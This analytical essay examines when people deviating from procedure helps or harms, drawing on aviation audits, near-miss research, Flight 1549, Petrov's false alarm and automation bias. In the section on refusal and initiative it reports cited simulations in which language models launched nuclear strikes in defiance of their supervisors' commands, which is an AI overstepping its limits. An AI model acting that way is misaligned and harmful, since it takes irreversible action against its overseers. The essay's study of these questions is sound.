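An unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end off the runway, which may justify a rule against landing from an unstable approach even though the risk is only one in 120,000. The unstable 4% of approaches precede 48% of runway excursions, and the stable 96% precede the other 52%, so the ratio is (48 ÷ 4) ÷ (52 ÷ 96). This ratio does not depend on the assumed accident rate, but it may exaggerate the effect of instability itself, since a gusty wind can both upset an approach and push a plane off the runway.

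The harmless landings are also a selected group. The Foundation's researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots and randomly assigned those who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the past five years to describe one or the other. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear (20% against 13% of the unstable landings), poor visibility (19% against 10%) and contaminated runways, such as wet or icy ones (12% against 6%). Pilots apparently break the rule more readily when conditions are forgiving, so their safe landings can't show what would happen if crews also continued in the worst conditions.

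Going around also has dangers. It carries a higher risk of losing control of the plane than other phases of flight, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. If all 38,800 crews had gone around, about 3,900 would have had such an outcome, close to the 4,000 poor landings in the table, though the two kinds of outcome may differ greatly in severity. By the estimate above, full compliance would prevent at most 0.3 excursions per million approaches, so one accident in every 120,000 go-arounds would cancel the benefit. That accident rate could even outweigh the benefit, because people usually survive a runway excursion but seldom survive a loss of control near the ground.

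Blajev and Curtis call non-compliance arguably the greatest threat to flight safety, but they accept that a crew should go around only when landing is the riskier choice. They found that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, and that the Foundation's own guidance might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. They proposed new guidelines for airlines to try. An airline can also avoid much of the dilemma by having fewer unstable approaches. Klinect found several airlines with rates below 1%. These airlines typically ask crews to be stable by 1,500 feet, and talk to pilots afterwards about approaches that went wrong.

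### How luck passes for safety

A pilot cannot work out the risk from their own experience. The median pilot in the Foundation's survey had flown 10,000 hours. At an assumed 2.5 hours a flight, that is 4,000 landings, about 155 of them from approaches that the rule required the crew to abandon. If each of those 155 landings carried a one in 1,000 risk of an accident, more than a hundred times the estimate above, the pilot would still have an 86% chance of never having one. Yet that risk would cause about 39 accidents per million approaches, making flying far more dangerous than it is.

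Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge such escapes, or near misses, which they define as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same rating as the successful one, and both were rated significantly higher than the one who failed. Baron and Hershey had shown that people rate a decision lower when bad luck spoils its outcome, and this study found that people also give full credit when good luck prevents a failure.

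In a second set of studies, people made decisions themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same information about failures, but gave only one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. In another task, students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover for payoffs and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. People who knew about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often.

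It is reasonable to become a little more confident after a run of safe outcomes, and the researchers considered whether their participants were doing that. They concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. If so, quoting accident statistics to a crew may not change much, because the crew can accept the numbers and still feel the danger is small.

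The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin distinguish near misses that people see as a disaster that did not happen from those they see as a disaster that almost happened. The second view makes people more careful. Airlines seem to respond similarly. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives a fire on board as an example of a near miss with obvious danger, and a plane rolling on the runway when it should have stopped as an example of one without clear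 warning.

Pilots may be less complacent than this suggests. In the Foundation's survey, pilots describing an unstable landing mostly said that the landing had been normal. But when asked whether they should have decided differently, their agreement averaged 4.15 on a six-point scale, against 1.43 for pilots describing a go-around. About 43% said that the event had changed their view of flying unstable approaches. Their companies had mostly neither supported nor criticised the decision. The respondents were volunteers describing a rule they had broken, so some may have overstated their regret. Still, their answers suggest that an airline can fail to learn from a lucky landing even when the pilots who made it have doubts.

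### Shortcuts and refusals

The audits seldom record the kind of deviation that makes someone famous. Most of the breaches they count are routine shortcuts, which people take to save time or effort, expecting no harm, and would take again the next day. In a principled refusal, someone declines to act because they believe the act would be wrong or dangerous in that situation. They usually give something up by refusing, and they may face the choice once in a career. The 49% figure therefore doesn't show how often refusals turn out well, and a pilot's habit of skipping callouts is poor evidence about an officer who doubts a missile alarm.

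In an airliner, the closest thing to a principled refusal may be a first officer who insists on a go-around when the captain wants to land. That first officer defies a superior by enforcing the company's rule, and obeying the captain is one way crews come to break it. Among pilots who had gone around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who had landed. Pilots who had landed were also more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them.

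The audits have other limits:

- Crews may behave better with an observer behind them, so the true share of flights with a deliberate breach is probably above 49%.
- Airlines choose whether to take part. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) describes the programme as voluntary and does not require airlines to share the results with the regulator.
- The archive is far too small to contain accidents. At two accidents per million flights, 20,000 flights would produce 0.04 of them. Observers can link a breach to a further error or a bad landing, but they would need to watch about three million flights to expect one excursion after an unstable approach.

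A breach can also be a sign that the procedure is bad. Cord and Powell recommend treating deliberate non-compliance this way, and report that their analysis led Air Mobility Command to simplify checklists and change procedures. A rule that 97% of experienced people break may need rewriting as well as enforcing. But a breach of a bad procedure can still be a mistake, since a crew that skips a clumsy checklist can miss something important.

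### The checklist on US Airways Flight 1549

Procedures fit worst in emergencies that their writers did not foresee. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger and First Officer Jeffrey Skiles had about three and a half minutes before the plane came down. The checklist for losing both engines was written for a plane at cruising altitude, and they had time for only about a third of it. Before asking Skiles to start it, Sullenberger switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. That step came much later in the checklist. He landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

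The US National Transportation Safety Board called the early start critical in its accident report. Starting early secured the plane's electrical supply, which preserved all the flight-control protections that keep an Airbus from stalling. The investigators concluded that the crew would not have reached this step if they had followed the checklist in order.

It is unusually clear that strict compliance would have left Sullenberger without full protection against a stall in the last seconds, when he was flying slowly with the nose high. He might have managed the same landing by hand, or he might have stalled and hit the water much harder. The counterfactual share for a fatal crash could be substantial, but the report's finding about the generator does not establish how large it is.

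Sullenberger's deviation was also mild. He took one of the checklist's steps early, while Skiles worked through the rest. The investigators then recommended a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, so that future crews would not have to improvise.

Another captain acted ahead of the procedure in February 2015, when one engine of a TransAsia Airways turboprop lost power just after take-off from Taipei. The captain throttled back the working engine without going through the steps for confirming which one had lost power. The crash killed 43 of the 58 people on board. Taiwan's investigators treated it as a failure to follow procedure, so it is unlikely to appear in a collection of stories about disobedience. Even at the time, a pilot could have recognised that this decision was riskier than the earlier captain's decision to start a generator. Running an unneeded generator uses a little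 fuel, whereas throttling back the wrong engine removes the only thrust the plane has left.

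## What rules can be drawn from rare cases

Flight 1549 was a single rare event, and the investigators drew a narrow rule from it: pilots should have a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. They could have drawn the much broader rule that captains should take checklist steps in whatever order they think best. Sullenberger's landing fits both rules, but the broader one would also have applied to the captain in Taipei who throttled back the wrong engine.

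Even if Sullenberger was right, whether pilots should be free to do as he did depends on every act that this freedom would allow, including those of pilots who are mistaken. The famous stories don't contain the evidence needed to judge that.

### What writers have concluded from Petrov

Writers on nuclear weapons and AI often cite Petrov, usually to argue for keeping people in control of the weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that human control was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, with Petrov as a prominent example. They say his decision can count as an act of disobedience and ask, "can military AI systems that control dangerous weapons permit this type of human disobedience?" They question whether anyone should build such systems if they are too dangerous to allow it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025),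 in *Out of the Loop*, use the false alarm to illustrate how an automated nuclear system could fail, and worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine. A blunter version of the argument is that the false alarm could have started a war if an AI had been in control that night.

Both papers misdescribe what Petrov did. Fujimoto and Benz write that he declared a false alarm instead of "following procedure and notifying leadership", and Schwartz and Horowitz write that he "decided not to report this warning up the chain of command". In fact he reported by telephone, and the system passed the alarm up the chain by itself. Horowitz had described this correctly six years earlier in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), which says that Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. Chatham House's account also says that he relayed the data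 upwards as a false alarm. It adds that he may have prevented a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to receive a launch order.

Petrov added his opinion to a warning that other people could also see, so the outcome did not depend on his judgement alone. A rule that let operators withhold alarms would go further than he did, and it would remove the checks that could have caught his error if he had been wrong.

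### Which conclusions survive

If Petrov could neither start nor stop a launch, his case is poor evidence that the world needs officers who disobey. That would not weaken the argument against trusting automated warnings. The computer rated a false detection as highly reliable and then reported four more launches. Those errors would be just as worrying if the officer on duty had confirmed all five reports.

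The argument for keeping people between the warning and the weapons also holds, though unlike the usual version it doesn't depend on disobedience. By Podvig's account, the main safeguards were the headquarters above Petrov, the preliminary command and the practice of waiting for nuclear explosions, none of which required anyone to disobey. Soviet engineers built the last of these into a semi-automatic system known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker only if it had detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership.

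The effect of putting an AI in Petrov's place would have depended on who or what it reported to. A program that confirmed every alarm would have removed one check out of several. If programs had also replaced the headquarters and the political leaders, and had fired on satellite data alone, the result could have been catastrophic.

The praise for Petrov himself also survives, since following his intuition in such a rigid hierarchy took "courage and guts", as Podvig told Korducki.

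### When the person in control trusts the machine

Keeping a person in control helps only if that person is willing to disbelieve the machine. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, crews operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues point out that people made the final decision to fire in both cases. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

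These crews are among the cases missing from the Petrov story, since they too could have rejected a false signal but didn't. The investigators attributed this partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of one's own judgement.

Better machines can make automation bias worse. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated system tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems that the system had not pointed out, and trusted it even when their training suggested that the plane might be in danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old warning computer raises a false alarm on 1 night in 100 and its sceptical operators catch 90% of them, so that one gets past them on 1 night in 1,000. If a new computer raises a false alarm on only 1 night in 1,000 but its operators have stopped checking, just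 as many get through. Petrov had good reason to doubt the Oko system because his usual job was fixing its faults, but someone who has watched a system work perfectly for ten years has no such reason.

People also commonly trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better, and lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing mistakes. Telling operators to be more like Petrov might correct the Patriot crews' excessive trust in automation, or it might produce operators who ignore a machine that is usually right.

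### What a permission to deviate is worth

An institution might consider letting its staff deviate whenever they believe that an order or an alarm is mistaken. The average value of each deviation that results is:

(share that are right × counterfactual share × harm avoided) − (share that are harmful × harm done)

A deviation counts as right here if the person correctly judges that the order or alarm is mistaken. The counterfactual share allows for the chance that somebody else would have caught the mistake. Deviations that are neither right nor harmful count as zero. In the table, which uses invented numbers, 2% of deviations are right, 8% are harmful, and each harmful one does 50 units of harm.

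| Counterfactual share | Harm avoided | Expected gain | Expected loss | Value per deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | +16 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 20 | 4 | +16 |

With a counterfactual share of 10% and a disaster of 1,000 units, the permission does more harm than good, even though the disaster is twenty times as bad as a harmful deviation. The permission becomes worthwhile if nobody else would have caught the mistakes, or if the disaster is ten times worse. At the 10% share, its harm and benefit are equal when the disaster is 2,000 units.

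The best defence of learning from rare cases is that, when the stakes are extreme, permission to deviate can be worth having even if only 2% of the people who use it are right and only a tenth of those make any difference. Someone who wants to give missile officers more latitude doesn't have to show that they are usually right when they deviate.

But the calculation increases only the harm that a good decision can avoid. In a post where a good decision can avoid 10,000 units of harm, a bad one can probably do more than 50. If it does 500, the expected loss rises to 40 and the value of the permission falls to −20. The defence works for deviations that can prevent a catastrophe but cannot cause one, so its strength depends heavily on which acts the permission covers.

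It also matters whether other people can catch the deviator's mistakes. The headquarters above Petrov might have corrected him if he had confirmed a false alarm, so he deserves less credit. But they had radars, so they might also have caught the mistake if he had rejected a real alarm. If the levels above catch nine in ten mistakes of both kinds, the average harm falls from 50 to 5 and the value in the table's first row changes from −2 to +1.6. A concealed deviation, like Yoshida's, loses this protection.

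Permission to deviate also changes who deviates. Most of the people in the famous stories risked punishment, and that risk probably deterred others who were less sure. Suppose that 10 people a year deviate under a strict rule and 5 of them are right, while under a permission 100 people deviate and 10 are right. A researcher who studied only the strict institution would expect half of the deviations under the permission to be right. But the permission adds 90 deviations, of which only 5, or fewer than 6%, are right. The formula depends on the success rate among those extra deviations, and researchers can't get that rate from stories about people who acted without permission.

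### The doubter and the real attack

The nuclear alarms on record were all false, so an officer who rejected every alarm out of habit would have been right every time. To tell good judgement from habitual doubt, we would also need to know how the officer would respond to a real attack.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 alarms are real. A careful officer correctly judges 90% of the real alarms and 90% of the false ones, while a habitual doubter rejects every alarm.

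| | False alarms rejected (of 990) | Real attacks confirmed (of 10) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | 891 | 9 | 90% |
| Habitual doubter | 990 | 0 | 99% |

The doubter looks better on the total, and better still to a historian whose records contain only false alarms. Which officer is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the leaders will wait for explosions before they retaliate, missing a real attack loses them a few minutes of warning. For a Patriot crew, missing a real attack can let an enemy missile through, so simply telling the crews to distrust their radar would be a bad response to the two shootdowns.

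Officials who decide whether to evacuate a coast before a hurricane can also make two kinds of error, but they get more feedback because hurricanes do arrive. *After the Storm Has Passed* (Lee, Lampel and Shapira, 2020), a review of research on how organisations learn from crises, describes a study of these decisions. Ordering a needless evacuation and failing to order a necessary one can hurt different people, who put pressure on the officials. According to the study, this pressure can lead to decisions that are bad for society as a whole. Similar pressure could affect the decisions of a warning officer whose superiors have seen hundreds of false alarms and no attacks.

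A reputation for doubt can also do harm when no alarm sounds, because nuclear deterrence depends partly on convincing an enemy that retaliation will happen. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied the threat that Russia made. In all three samples they found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or more effective if an automated system would carry it out, although the results were not consistent. They stress that governments should not treat this as a reason to build such systems. But the findings suggest why a government might want fewer people who could refuse, and anyone who proposes more latitude for operators has to account for that incentive.

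### Why refusal and initiative need separate rules

Petrov declined to confirm an attack, and in the popular version of the B-59 story Arkhipov declined to agree to a launch. An officer who fires a missile without orders because he believes war has begun also trusts his own judgement over procedure. But cases of refusal don't show how often such an officer would be right.

The two kinds of mistake also add up differently. Suppose that 100 missile crews each have an independent 1% chance of badly misjudging a crisis. If the crews can only refuse orders, on average one crew will refuse a valid order. If any crew can also launch on its own, there is a 63% chance that at least one will start a war by mistake. A refusal is also easier to correct, since somebody else can often make up for it, while a launched missile can't be recalled.

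"Disobedience" covers both refusal and initiative, so a consistent argument about AI can look inconsistent. Fujimoto and Benz admire Petrov's disobedience but fear that AI systems will disobey. The simulations they cite show initiative, with now-superseded language models launching nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. A designer can coherently want a machine that cannot fire without an order and operators who are free to reject its advice.

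Petrov's case is a poor guide to whether the machine itself should be able to refuse an order. When about thirty Soviet command centres received a mistaken alert order in the 1970s, different people in each one had to decide what to do. Thirty copies of the same program would probably all decide the same way, so if a flaw made one reject a valid order, no other copy would carry it out.

Refusing an order is also not always the cautious choice. Yoshida refused an order to stop, so the pumps kept running. A weapon with a general right to refuse orders could refuse an order to cease fire. It would be safer to let it decline to start an attack but require it to obey any order to stop. That rule would be wrong for a reactor's cooling pumps, because stopping them is usually more dangerous than keeping them running. Designers therefore have to work out which state of each process is safe before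 deciding which orders someone may refuse.

### Four rules that fit the same cases

Someone who accepts the popular version of Petrov's story could draw any of these rules from it.

| Rule | What it would have given Petrov | What can happen if the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second, independent sensor | Something to check the satellite against | The other sensor may expose the mistake |
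| Give more people a veto but no power to act | Nothing, because he had no launch to block | A necessary act comes late or not at all |
| Protect people who report doubts | A way to report the system's faults before that night | Others investigate a doubt that proves unfounded |
| Give operators wide discretion | Clear authority to reject the alarm, or to confirm it | Any harm that the post makes possible |

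The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the additional sensor. According to Forden and colleagues, it apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic in the year after Petrov's alarm. The American missile fields were then always visible from two very different angles, at least one of which would be free of reflections at any moment. This removes the fault that caused the alarm, whoever is on duty, but does little against a fault that both satellites share, such as an error in common software. Also, if the rules require both sensors to agree, an attack that either of them misses will go unconfirmed.

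Giving several people a veto involves the same trade-off. Suppose three officers must all consent to a launch, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly. All three would approve an unjustified launch 1 time in 1,000, but at least one would block a justified launch about 27% of the time. Horowitz and colleagues call this conflict the "always-never dilemma". Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch when ordered and must never launch without authority, and the political scientist Scott Sagan considers meeting both demands effectively impossible. People who care mainly about preventing an accidental war will accept a high rate of wrongly blocked launches, but a government that fears a surprise attack may not.

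Protected reporting has the longest practical record of the four, and the best-known example is in aviation. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages and the FAA funds. Pilots, controllers and others can report anything they think is dangerous, and the staff remove the names of people and airlines. A pilot who reports a possible infraction gets limited immunity, meaning the FAA can still take action but won't suspend the pilot's certificate. Some pilots seem to file a few bare facts just to get immunity, but others write detailed accounts of dangers that involve no infraction.

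The system doesn't protect pilots who break a rule on purpose, however good their reason, and it has no power to change anything. Tamuz recounts that the system's analysts noticed skilled pilots nearly losing control in the turbulent wake of Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The warning didn't reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents. A programme run jointly by American Airlines, its pilots' association and the FAA had more influence, because its members could rewrite the airline's procedures and retrain its pilots. But a single airline receives fewer reports, and may dismiss a problem as a fluke when national data would show a pattern.

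Reporting could have helped in several of the famous cases before anyone had to defy an order. Petrov's colleagues knew about the satellite system's shortcomings, and TEPCO's engineers knew about the tsunami estimate. But their superiors knew too, so a channel for reporting doubts would have helped only if it reached someone else with the power to act.

Of the four rules, only wide discretion would cover Nelson or House, and it is useful in unforeseen situations that leave no time to ask. It also needs the most evidence, because its value depends on how often people use it badly. Where a second sensor, a protected report or a narrow veto would deal with the same danger, an institution can adopt that instead without knowing how good its staff's judgement is in general.

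### What a single case can teach

Institutions can't always wait for more data. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), the classic defence of learning from very few events, examines how organisations interpret rare events when history "is not generous with experience". An organisation can study a rare event in more detail than it would a routine one, or it can simulate experience it never had.

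A rare case is much better evidence for adding a sensor than for trusting operators' instincts. One false alarm was enough to show that a computer can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong. One careful reconstruction suggested how the sun, the clouds and the satellite had lined up, and from that an engineer could work out why a second viewing angle would help. Neither lesson requires a base rate, but a lesson about how often officers judge alarms correctly does, and the details of a single night can't provide one.

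March and colleagues say their own strategies are "not guaranteed" to produce valid knowledge, better performance or even consistent agreement about what happened. They also distinguish between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. Most people who tell the popular story of Petrov, for example, agree on a version that is partly wrong. According to a reader's 2007 notes on their paper, an event is critical because of its place in history, its place in the development of beliefs, and its power as a metaphor. A lone officer who disbelieves a computer is a powerful metaphor for people worried about AI, but that is not evidence that officers like him are a reliable safeguard.

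Later research gives some support to the idea that organisations can learn from rare events. Lee and colleagues summarise a study of fatal accidents in American coal mines between 1983 and 2006, which found that organisations became less likely to have a disaster after their own disasters, minor accidents, and disasters elsewhere. But the lessons they draw can be too narrow. The oil company BP improved safety in its refineries after an explosion killed 15 people in Texas in 2005, and in its pipelines after a leak in Alaska in 2006. It did not recognise its wider problem of sacrificing safety for profit, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people.

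A lesson drawn from a case can be too narrow or too broad, and the facts of the case may not show which. Even a large number of close calls can be ambiguous. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports counts of near collisions at several American airports, including 21 in 253,360 encounters between aircraft at Atlanta and 5 in 16,433 at Memphis, where the rate was almost four times as high. The researchers behind the figures ask whether a higher rate means an airport is more dangerous or its staff are better at handling planes close together. The same question applies to an officer who has come through several false alarms.

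Simulation could answer part of the question. An air force could run exercises in which officers face a mixture of simulated attacks and false alarms without knowing which is which, and count how often they miss an attack or confirm a false alarm. This would provide data on responses to attacks, which the historical record lacks. The results would need careful interpretation, because an officer who knows that it is an exercise can confirm an attack without fearing that anyone will die.
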